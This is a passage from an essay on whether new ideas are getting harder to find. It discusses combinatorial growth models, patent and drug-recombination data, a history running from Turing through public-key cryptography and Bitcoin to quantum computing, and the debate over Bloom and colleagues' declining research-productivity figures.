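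The slowdown in new codes is a problem for Jones's model if codes are its ingredients. Bellina and colleagues show that the number of codes rose by a roughly constant amount each year until 1980. With a thin tail, that would make productivity grow linearly rather than exponentially. But finished inventions may also serve as ingredients, and their number has grown exponentially. The data can't settle this, because codes don't show how many inventions are useful as parts of later ones.

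Jones also tests the model with patents, treating each one as a recipe that beats the previous best. In Kortum's model, the number of patents should be the same every year. The number of recipes tried grows by a constant percentage, but the chance that each one sets a record falls just as fast. In the combinatorial model, the number of patents should rise exponentially. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which yields about 0.7 new records on average, however many recipes came before. Researchers also add more ingredients each year than the year before.

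When Kortum wrote, the number of patents per year seemed constant, since American inventors had received about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received slightly more. Changes in patent law could explain part of the increase, so Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their yearly number rose more than twentyfold over about a century, but it was nearly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. The rise is evidence against Kortum's constant number, but the combinatorial model predicts smooth growth and doesn't explain the 30-year pause.

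A rising number of patents also doesn't mean that progress is getting easier. With a thin tail, each record adds about the same amount to productivity, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. In the example where the best productivity equals N, a typical record adds about 1.4, which is a 14 percent improvement when productivity is 10 and a 1.4 percent improvement when it is 100. Exponential growth in this model therefore requires more and more new ideas.

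### New drugs from known chemical groups

Patent codes depend on how examiners describe an invention. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, used a more objective measure, the functional groups in drug molecules. These small clusters of atoms largely determine how a molecule reacts, and software can identify them from the molecule's structure. Paracetamol, for example, has two attached to a ring of carbon atoms.

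Teng studied 13,786 patented anti-allergy drugs from 310 companies. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs combined known chemical groups in a way new to the company, and 13 percent contained a group that no earlier anti-allergy drug had used. The rest rearranged a combination the company had already used. Over that period, the share of drugs with a new group fell from 20 percent to 8 percent, while the share of recombinations rose from 68 percent to 82 percent. The number of new drugs stayed at about 650 a year.

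The 79 percent includes combinations that another company had already patented. Counting only combinations that were new to the whole market lowers the figure to 65 percent. Some of the decline in new groups may also come from the database, which has few records from before 1985. A group that chemists had already used in an unrecorded drug would count as new when it first appeared in the database, and this error should become less common as the database grows.

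A company that had used twice as many functional groups as another patented only about twice as many new drugs over the next five years. But doubling the number of groups squares the number of possible combinations, so going from 20 groups to 40 raises it from about a million to about a trillion. We would expect this gap from Weitzman's argument, since companies seem to be limited by how many drugs they can develop rather than how many they can imagine.

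Teng also built a model of the industry in which companies either acquire groups that are new to them or recombine groups they already have. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 percent at first and to zero in the long run. This happens because Teng assumes that as the number of known groups grows, a company's next discovery is more likely to duplicate another company's, so truly new groups become ever rarer. The falling share of new groups supports this assumption, but two decades of data on one kind of drug cannot show that the decline would continue until no new groups were left.

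Counting drugs also gives the same weight to a minor variation and a major advance. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new group raised the company's share price more when they were patented, and later patents cited them more often. As recombinations replaced such drugs, the steady 650 drugs a year may have become less valuable. Even if their value had stayed constant, a steady number would not produce exponential growth in Jones's model, which requires the number of improvements to rise each year.

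## From Turing's computability to digital money

Counts of patents and drugs show how often inventors combine ideas, but learning whether one discovery made another possible requires following particular discoveries through time. Nielsen's example on the Dwarkesh Podcast goes from a question in logic through secret codes to cryptocurrency.

### From logic to the cost of computing

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of formal logic follows from the axioms. Logicians called this the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to define exactly what counts as a mechanical procedure.

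Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his definition of computable numbers on what a person does when calculating on paper. His imaginary machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. At each step it scans one square. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints alternating 0s and 1s forever.

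The rules of any such machine fit in a finite table, and Turing showed how to write the table as a single whole number. One machine can therefore read another's rules from its tape, like any other data. Turing designed a universal machine that reads these rules and follows them, so it can carry out any computation that another such machine can. He also proved that no machine can solve the decision problem. Alonzo Church had just reached the same conclusion using a very different definition of computability.

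Turing separated the problems a machine can solve from those it can't, but a solvable problem may still take too long. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns founded computational complexity, the study of how hard solvable problems are to compute, by counting the steps a Turing machine takes. Presburger's procedure for questions about addition always gives an answer, but in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the number of steps any such procedure needs can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the question.

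Complexity theorists put a problem in the class P if a Turing machine can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains every problem for which a machine can check a proposed answer that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. One example is the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a set of weights that adds up to a given total. With 100 weights, checking a selection takes at most 99 additions, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible selections.

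### Secrets between strangers

A calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse can protect a secret. Roger Needham of Cambridge University used one to guard passwords. His computer stored only the result of putting each password through the function. When someone logged in, the computer put the typed password through the same function and compared the result with the stored one. A thief who stole the list of results could not log in with them.

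In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) adopted the name one-way functions for calculations of this kind and hoped to use them to solve two problems that computer networks had made pressing. The first was how to distribute keys. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which they usually sent by courier. Diffie points out in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that a network of 1,000 people has about half a million pairs, each of which may need a key. The second problem was signatures. Anyone can copy a digital message perfectly, so it was hard to see how such a message could carry a signature that nobody could forge.

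Diffie arrived at public-key cryptography by combining Needham's idea with a military one. Since the 1950s, some air-defence radars had sent each approaching aircraft a random challenge, which a friendly aircraft encrypted correctly and sent back. But an enemy who captured the radar also captured its key. Diffie wanted a challenger that could recognise the right answer without being able to work it out. This required a one-way function with a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes the function easy to reverse. If Alice publishes the function and keeps the trapdoor, anyone can encrypt a message to her and only she can read it. She can also sign a message by running the function backwards, and anyone can check her signature by running it forwards.

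Diffie and Hellman had no practical trapdoor function, and *Some Quotes* records that a reviewer was "unconvinced" by their suggestions. But Hellman found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly chooses 6, divides 3⁶ by 17 and announces the remainder, 15. Bob secretly chooses 7, does the same with 3⁷, and announces 11. Alice then raises Bob's 11 to the sixth power, Bob raises Alice's 15 to the seventh, and each divides the result by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which is their key, because both have calculated the remainder of 3⁴². With numbers 200 binary digits long, each calculation takes at most 400 multiplications. An eavesdropper using the best method Diffie and Hellman knew would need about 10³⁰ operations to find the key.

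Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, supplied a trapdoor function in 1978. Cryptographers call it RSA after their initials. With very small numbers it works like this:

1. Alice chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. She chooses e = 3 and d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
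4. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 and the two primes secret.
5. Bob wants to send the message 4. He calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
6. Alice calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.

Cubing a number and then raising the result to the seventh power gives the number's 21st power. Leonhard Euler proved a theorem which implies that 4²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 4²¹ leaves a remainder of 4. To sign the message 4, Alice calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can check her signature by cubing 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

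Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out Alice's secret number, so the system is safe only if n is too large to factor. Rivest and colleagues estimated that, at a million operations a second, the fastest method they knew would factor a 50-digit number in about four hours and a 200-digit number in 3.8 billion years.

British government cryptographers had already found much of this in secret. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage their huge stocks of keys, but everyone thought it obvious that secret messages required a shared secret. A wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The noise would hide the call from eavesdroppers, and the caller would need no key. Ellis realised that the receiver could take part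 in the encryption, and in 1970 he proved that this could work in principle with enormous look-up tables. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson later found the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that the two Americans knew nothing of this work, which Britain made public in 1997.

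### Digital cash and double spending

Digital signatures made digital money conceivable. Rivest and colleagues suggested signed electronic cheques, each with a unique number so that a bank would honour only the first copy it received. But the bank would learn who had paid whom. Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, warned that the design of electronic payments could affect both personal privacy and crime, and wanted a system that addressed both.

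Chaum's blind signature lets a bank sign a banknote without seeing its number. Suppose the bank uses the small RSA key from the example above and Alice wants it to sign note number 4. She picks a secret number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and asks the bank to sign 4 × 8 = 32 instead. The bank calculates 32⁷ and returns the remainder, which is also 32. Alice divides by 2 and gets 16, the same signature the bank would have produced by signing 4 directly. In Chaum's Scientific American article, the bank uses a signature that means "worth one dollar" and takes a dollar from Alice's account.

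Because the note is only a number, Alice can copy it and pay two shops with the same note, which is called double spending. A bank can prevent this by keeping a list of every spent note, but then each shop has to contact the bank before it hands over the goods.

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes a scheme that lets shops accept electronic notes without contacting the bank and exposes cheats afterwards. Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that a customer, Alice, stays anonymous unless she spends a note twice. Each note contains many copies of her identity, each split into two pieces that reveal nothing separately. The shop chooses at random which piece of each pair to see. If Alice spends the note again at a second shop, the two shops will almost certainly choose different pieces from at least one pair, and the bank can join them to identify her.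 With 20 pairs, her chance of escaping detection is about one in a million.

Chaum's systems still needed a bank to issue the notes and catch the cheats. His company, DigiCash, filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

### A ledger without a bank

Without the bank, strangers would have to keep a shared record of payments that none of them could falsify. In ACM Queue, Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark (2017) traced the origins of Bitcoin's record and found that most of its parts came from research that had little to do with money.

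The data structure came from Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who wanted a digital notary to prove when a document was written. They used one-way hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string. Each new record includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old record has to alter every later one too. From the mid-1990s the company Surety sold this service and published hashes in newspaper advertisements so that nobody could replace the whole chain unnoticed.

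Linked records don't help when people hold different versions of the chain. Alice could send Bob a version in which she pays him, and send Carol another in which the same money goes to Carol. Leslie Lamport and others had studied since 1982 how computers can agree when some of them send false information, but their methods required a large enough majority of the computers to follow the rules. That is hard to guarantee on an open network, where one person can pose as thousands of participants.

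The remedy came from research on junk email. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that mail programs accept a message only if the sender's computer had spent a few seconds on a puzzle. An ordinary user would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer with a million messages would need weeks. Adam Back independently designed a simpler version, hashcash, in 1997. The sender has to find an input whose hash begins with, say, ten zeros in binary. Each try has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of success, so the sender needs about 1,000 tries on average, while the receiver can check the answer with one. Such puzzles, known as proof of work, failed to stop spam, possibly because spammers could buy much faster hardware than ordinary users had. But in 2005 James Aspnes and colleagues proposed using them to allocate votes in proportion to computing power, so that a person posing as a thousand voters on one computer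 would gain nothing.

Satoshi Nakamoto, whose real identity is unknown, combined these parts in 2008. Computers called miners gather new payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle tied to it. The winner adds the block to the ledger and receives newly created bitcoins. Other miners reject blocks with invalid payments and build on the version of the ledger with the most work behind it. If Alice signs the same coin over to both Bob and Carol, only the payment that enters the ledger first counts. To reverse it, she would have to redo the work on its block and every later one faster than everyone else could extend the ledger. She could reliably do that only with more than half of all mining power.

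Narayanan and Clark conclude that nearly all of Bitcoin's technical components dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and that Nakamoto's achievement was combining them. Two earlier proposals, b-money and bit gold, had treated puzzle solutions as money but had no secure way to settle disagreements about who owned it. Nakamoto instead used the puzzles to protect the ledger of ownership, and paid miners in the currency it records. The ledger is secure only if miners want the currency, which is valuable only if the ledger is secure. Researchers studying how computers reach agreement had assumed that enough participants would be honest, but Nakamoto's payments gave participants a reason to be honest.

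Bitcoin is a clear case of recombination, and it came late, since almost all of its ingredients were at least ten years old. Academics then ignored it for several years. Bitcoin also opened new problems. Programming-language researchers began looking for bugs in smart contracts, programs that move money automatically, and other researchers revived the old work on agreement.

### Quantum computers and new codes

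Another line of work leads from Turing back to RSA. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, which can combine many possibilities. Nielsen asked why nobody had invented the idea in the 1950s, when John von Neumann was an expert in both computing and quantum mechanics. Nielsen's answer is that two conditions came together around 1980. Home computers got many more people thinking about computation, and new traps for single ions let physicists manipulate individual quantum states. Richard Feynman published a founding paper of quantum computing in 1982. Deutsch followed in 1985 with a quantum version of Turing's machine, which he thought could efficiently simulate any physical system.

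In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. His method relies on finding the length of a repeating cycle. When the powers of 5 are divided by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then these ten numbers repeat. The fifth, halfway through the cycle, is 23. The numbers on either side of 23 are 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24, which shares the factor 3. These factors are the primes Alice wanted to hide. For a 200-digit number, ordinary computers would take far too long to find the length of the cycle, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. A related method breaks Diffie and Hellman's key exchange and the signatures that protect bitcoins.

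In 1978, Rivest and colleagues suggested that cryptographers look for alternatives in case RSA failed. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for public-key systems designed to resist quantum computers. Two of them rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third uses only hash functions and descends from a signature scheme of Lamport's that Diffie and Hellman described in 1976.

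In Lamport's scheme, the sender prepares two secret numbers for each binary digit of the message, puts each number through a one-way function, and publishes the results. To sign, the sender reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the digit is 0 or 1. Diffie and Hellman called this only a partial solution because it made messages about a hundred times longer. Shor's discovery made this kind of scheme far more valuable. But quantum-resistant codes, like crops bred to undo the damage from fertiliser, give researchers work without adding much to what people can do, because the codes mainly preserve security that people already had.

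### Were the later ideas already there in 1936?

Nielsen said that public-key cryptography was hidden in the theory of computation from the start, and that the theory also contains the ideas behind cryptocurrency. This is true of RSA in the sense that Turing's universal machine could have run it, and the proof that it works uses Euler's theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. But RSA was also hidden in arithmetic long before Turing, so there is no special reason to trace it to his work in 1936.

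Diffie and Hellman observe that in a public-key system, the public information completely determines the secret, which stays hidden only because computing it takes too much work. Similarly, someone with unlimited time could have derived RSA from the axioms of arithmetic. But people have limited time, and we learn almost nothing about how much effort an idea takes to find by knowing that it follows from the axioms.

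The claim is weaker for Bitcoin, which works only if people accept the coins and miners would rather earn them than cheat, and no theorem about computation implies that they will. Quantum computing needed quantum mechanics as well as the theory of computation. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, but with every general method known when Shor wrote, the time required grows exponentially with the size of the quantum computer.

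All these ideas belonged to the possibility space in 1936, as they had in 1636. This is true on both the finite-pool and the generative picture, so it can't help us choose between them. To support the generative picture, we would need evidence that the earlier discoveries made the later ones easier to reach, and did so quickly enough to replace what researchers had used up.

Discoveries within public-key cryptography seem to have become harder quite soon. Diffie wrote in 1988 that the systems that still looked practical and secure were all closely related, and that the search for different ones had had little success. Researchers had found the main methods within about three years and then spent a decade adding little to them. People who think the stock of discoveries is fixed and people who think it is replenished both expect such a slowdown within a single field, so the new fields that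 followed are better evidence for replenishment.

### What came from elsewhere

Public-key cryptography drew less on the theory of computation than the sequence of dates suggests. Diffie and Hellman studied three main candidates for a one-way function. Diffie found one of them, the knapsack problem, in a textbook chapter on complexity, but Ellis reports that codes built on it are weak. One reason is that complexity theorists had studied how hard a problem is in the worst case, while a code has to be hard to break in nearly every case. The other two candidates, factoring and the powers used in the key exchange, came from number theory. Rivest and colleagues trusted factoring to be hard because mathematicians since Pierre de Fermat, in the seventeenth century, had failed to find an easy way to do it.

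Cheap electronics mattered at least as much. Decrypting a 200-digit RSA message may take about 1,300 multiplications of 200-digit numbers, each involving 40,000 products of single digits. A clerk working nonstop at one product a second would need about 20 months. Rivest and colleagues said a fast computer of 1978 needed a few seconds. So RSA would have been useless in 1936 even if someone had thought of it. Few people would have wanted it either, because strangers had little reason to exchange secret messages before computer networks let them do business at a distance.

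| Discovery | Ingredients from outside the theory of computation |
|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | number theory, cheap chips, computer networks, aircraft identification |
| Digital cash | banking, worries about privacy |
| Bitcoin | document timestamps, defences against spam, the internet, economic incentives |
| Quantum computing | quantum mechanics, ion traps, home computers |

Bitcoin drew on Turing's machine, timestamps, spam research and the internet, which fits the generative view that discoveries in one field make others possible elsewhere. But a historian who credited each of the four with the whole of Bitcoin would count it four times.

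### Would the later steps have come without Turing?

Church's work makes it likely that logicians would have had a theory of computation by the late 1930s even without Turing. Engineers were also building computers for their own reasons. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable machine in Berlin in 1941, apparently without having read Turing's paper.

Public-key cryptography may not have needed Turing's work or complexity theory. In his history, Ellis traces his idea to a problem with military keys and a report about telephones, and credits neither. The observation behind RSA, that multiplication is easier than factoring, is older still. The economist William Stanley Jevons made it in 1874, when he challenged readers to find the two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799 (89,681 and 96,079). He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know them. But Jevons had no computers and no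 network of strangers who needed keys.

Quantum computing depends on Turing more directly, since Deutsch started from Turing's machine and replaced its classical physics with quantum physics. Complexity theory also depends on him more directly, although it might have used Church's definition of computability, or another one, instead.

Several other discoveries in this history had more than one discoverer. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, worked out a way to agree on keys in public, independently of Diffie and the British. Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare invented the main improvements to linked timestamps independently of Haber and Stornetta. Diffie and Hellman report that four people separately invented the rotor machine, the best-known cipher device of the twentieth century.

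When several people make the same discovery within a few years, the discovery has probably only recently come within reach, as we would expect from Kauffman's adjacent possible. Others were close behind, so losing any one of these people would usually have delayed the next step by years rather than prevented it. But repeated discovery is just as likely if many people are searching a fixed stock with the same new tools.

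### Chains chosen in hindsight

Nielsen picked this example because he knew how it turned out. Any important invention has a line of earlier discoveries behind it, whether or not discoveries usually lead to others. Similarly, everyone alive comes from an unbroken line of people who had children, even in a country whose population is shrinking.

Suppose each solved problem has a 50 percent chance of opening one new problem, which researchers then solve, and a 50 percent chance of opening none. The branching number is 0.5, so research soon dies out. But if researchers start with 1,000 problems, about 16 will lead to six or more further discoveries in a row. A historian who wrote about one of those 16 would find that each discovery led to the next, and might conclude that the supply of discoveries was endless.

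Even this successful history includes dead ends. Proof of work failed against spam, knapsack codes proved weak, and hashcash never became cash because users could not pass its tokens to one another. Accounts of Bitcoin can mention these as steps toward it, but they leave out fields that contributed to nothing famous.

A fair sample would need discoveries chosen without regard to what came of them. A historian could take every paper in the volume of the *Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society* that contains Turing's, and follow each one forward for the same number of years. The historian would count the workable problems each paper opened and how many of them researchers solved, and record the effort this took and what the results were worth. Papers that led nowhere would count as zero, and a discovery with five sources would give each a fifth of the credit. Repeating this for papers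 from 1976 would show whether the branching number had changed, although recent papers would need to be followed for as many years as the old ones.

A historian could not trace the links through citations alone. Nakamoto cited Haber and Stornetta but none of the research on agreement between computers, Merkle struggled for years to publish, and the British papers stayed secret for more than two decades. Other sources never appeared in a mathematics journal, such as Needham's password list and the radar challenges that gave Diffie the idea of a trapdoor.

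## Rising research costs and the supply of new fields

Nobody has followed a fair sample of discoveries forward in this way. Economists have instead measured how much research an industry or a country needs to keep improving at the same rate, which is easier. Their figures include failed research, because companies pay for research whether or not it succeeds.

The best-known measurements come from Bloom and colleagues, who tested the common assumption in growth economics that a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by a fixed percentage every year. If so, research productivity should stay constant. They looked for industries with good records of both progress and research spending, and converted the spending into effective researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If laboratories hire less able people at lower pay as they expand,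 each of those people counts as less than a full researcher.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung concerned chips. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the pace of doubling stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's spending gave falls by factors of 8 to 26. Bloom and colleagues kept the figure of 18 in the version they published in 2020.

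Nintil repeated the calculation for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the industry's equipment suppliers, leaving out companies that design chips. The effective number of researchers still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Adjusting the spending for consumer prices instead of wages gave nearly the same result.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table shows how research on these crops changed between 1969 and 2009.

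| Crop | Research on better seeds | Research productivity, seed research only | Research productivity, including crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | rose 23-fold | fell 19-fold | fell 6-fold |
| Cotton | rose 11-fold | fell 4-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | rose 6-fold | fell 12-fold | fell 4-fold |

Research productivity for corn fell by a larger factor than research grew because yield growth also slowed. The last column adds research on pesticides and herbicides, which grew less than research on seeds. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on which research is included, and for cotton this choice even determines whether productivity rose or fell.

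For medicine, Bloom and colleagues first counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. The number showed little trend after 1970, while drug companies spent far more on research. New drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, for a net 5-fold fall by 2014.

Some drugs save many more lives than others, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life people gain when a disease becomes less deadly. They multiplied the share of deaths the disease causes by the years each victim loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, shortens each victim's life by 10 years and becomes 4 percent less deadly, people gain 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years each, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

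They then divided the years gained by the number of scientific papers on cancer, or by the number that reported clinical trials. In 1985, each published trial corresponded to a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people from falling cancer deaths. By 2006, the gain per trial was just over one year. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and when research is measured by all cancer papers, productivity fell only 1.2-fold from 1975 to 2006. Papers are also a poor measure of effort, since scientists can report the same work in one paper or in three.

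Chips, crops and drugs might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined companies on US stock exchanges, measuring progress by growth in sales, employment or market value. Among 469 companies they could follow for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 9-fold on average, and it stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent of them. The main sample leaves out companies whose sales shrank over a decade, but the fall is still at least 6-fold when they are included. A bigger problem is that companies often join the stock market while growing fast and slow down as they mature, which would lower their measured research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

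### Do new product lines make up for the decline?

Nielsen objected that each of these cases follows one narrow metric. Nintil gives the example of AMD, a chip designer that raised its score on a standard speed test about sixfold between 2016 and 2020 without increasing its research spending. Its larger rival Intel spent much more and raised its score by a factor of 1.5. AMD may have learned from Intel's earlier work, but a count of transistors would not show the difference between them.

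Bloom and colleagues considered a more general version of the objection. Research productivity might fall within every product line but hold steady across the economy, because inventors keep moving to new fields, from steam to electricity and later to semiconductors and gene editing. They tested this by assuming that nobody can improve existing products, so all growth comes from new product lines. If researchers had remained as good at creating new lines as they were in the 1930s, research productivity across the economy should have held steady.

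US spending on research and other intellectual products paid for 23 times as many effective researchers in the 2000s as in the 1930s, but the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) fell by nearly half. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

Errors in the data are unlikely to explain such a large fall in research productivity. Official statistics may leave out much of the value of new products, but productivity could have stayed constant only if they left out about 98 percent of growth in the 2000s and almost none in the 1930s. The spending figures include films, books and software as well as research, and they exclude research abroad. Including foreign research might well make the fall larger, because the number of researchers has grown faster in Europe than in the United States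 since 1981.

Bloom and colleagues mention that their conclusion could be wrong if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. The number looking for new product lines might have stayed the same, and those researchers could be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because if the search for new product lines were still so rewarding, more people should have joined it as the population grew.

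But people who open a new field often earn little from it. The logicians of the 1930s received nothing from the computer industry. Companies may therefore have good reason to put their extra researchers into existing products, even if new fields are as easy to find as they ever were. The economy-wide figures cannot rule this out, but they do show that, with the searching people have actually done, new fields have not arrived fast enough to keep research productivity from falling.

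### How much harder each doubling gets

Research productivity fell somewhat faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far faster. To compare the two more fairly, Bloom and colleagues calculated β, the exponent that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, this is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For the US economy, β is 3.4 in the 2017 version of the paper and 3.1 in the published one.

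The table uses the 2017 figures. Its last column shows 2 to the power β, the factor by which the number of researchers must grow to keep the same percentage growth after technology has doubled.

| Case | β | Researchers needed after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Company sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 4.5 | 23 times |
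| Corn yields, seed research only | 7.2 | 147 times |

By this measure chips do much better than every other case in the table except cotton with crop protection included, which has a lower β of −0.9 because its research productivity rose. Each doubling of transistors requires only 15 percent more researchers, but chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors more than 20 times, and the increases compound. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying because computing is useful in so many industries that demand for better chips grew even faster than the cost of designing them.

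Fishing out requires β above 1, so these figures suggest that past discoveries made later ones harder to find for most crops and in the economy as a whole, but easier in chips.

However, β depends on how we measure progress. Suppose a chip's usefulness grows only as the tenth root of its number of transistors, so that a chip with 1,024 times as many transistors is twice as useful. Usefulness then grows about 3.5 percent a year instead of 35 percent. Research effort is the same and research productivity still falls about 7 percent a year, but β is now 2, and the same history would count as a clear case of fishing out. The history of chips therefore shows that each doubling of transistors takes only modestly more research effort than the last, but it doesn't show that the same is true of equally large gains in usefulness.

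### Is exponential growth a fair test?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to treating exponential growth as normal. DeLong was responding to an early draft, which estimated that the number of chip researchers had risen 25-fold. By DeLong's count, density had doubled 25 times, so chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, and it seemed odd to DeLong to call this "harder" because it took 25 times as many researchers.

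This objection is strong for chips. Density actually doubled about 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014, but even with that count, each researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as much density as one in 1971.

The objection accounts for much less of the decline in the other cases. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so counting absolute additions instead of percentages reduces the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 14-fold. Corn yields roughly doubled, so the 52-fold fall becomes about 26-fold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs and years of life rather than percentages of a growing total, and research productivity still fell.

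Percentages also have one advantage as a measure of how much discoveries are worth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a later comment on the same research, notes that innovations add less to people's well-being when those people are much richer. An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone who earns $10,000 than to someone who earns $100,000, while a 10 percent raise may matter about equally to both. If so, constant percentage growth is a fair standard for the value of progress, though DeLong is right that it is a very demanding standard for the size of each advance.

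Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare each period's growth with research from roughly the same period. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses its value.

Accounting for a delay between research and its effect on growth would not by itself remove the decline in research productivity. Suppose research takes 20 years to affect growth, and the number of researchers grows 4.3 percent a year, as it did in the United States after the 1930s. Today's research workforce is then 2.4 times as large as the one responsible for today's growth. The same ratio held 40 years ago, so accounting for the delay raises estimated research productivity by the same factor in every year and leaves its rate of decline unchanged. The delay changes the trend only if the growth rate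 of the research workforce changed.

Existing knowledge can lose its value. Insects and plant diseases, for example, evolve to overcome crops' defences, so breeders have to do some research just to keep yields from falling. The effort of replacing what has stopped working grows with the amount of knowledge in use, so research productivity can fall even if a new seed variety takes no more work to develop than it used to.

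### More patents, slower growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, except when they study drugs. Anything that stops a good idea from raising output therefore looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives an example in which companies breed better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) studies how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and a given percentage increase in a firm's research came with at least as large a percentage increase in its patents as in earlier decades. Asterisk, describing a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50 percent higher than in 1977, though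 the ratio varied too much for the rise to be certain. It also reports that breakthrough patents per dollar of research had tripled.

In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined. Suppose a typical firm's output per worker once grew 3 percent a year, with 1 point coming from patents and 2 from everything else. If everything else now adds only 1 point, growth has fallen by a third even though patents contribute as much as before.

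Asterisk concludes that the problem lies in markets. It cites research by Ryan Decker and others, who found that individual firms' productivity had kept growing at its old rate but less productive firms had taken customers from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders.

This may explain part of the slowdown in growth, but it cannot explain the figures for chips or drugs. Transistor density is a physical property of chips, and a drug is counted when regulators approve it, before anyone has bought it. Fort and colleagues' records also begin in 1977, after most of the fall in economy-wide research productivity had already happened. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, that productivity fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s and only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

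### Do patents measure ideas?

Patents measure ideas more directly than sales growth does, but inventors don't patent everything, and they patent some things mainly for legal reasons. In 1982 the US Congress set up a single court for patent appeals, which upheld patents more often than earlier courts had. Companies also collect patents to bargain with rivals or to defend themselves in lawsuits. For these reasons, patents per dollar of research could rise even if ideas per dollar did not.

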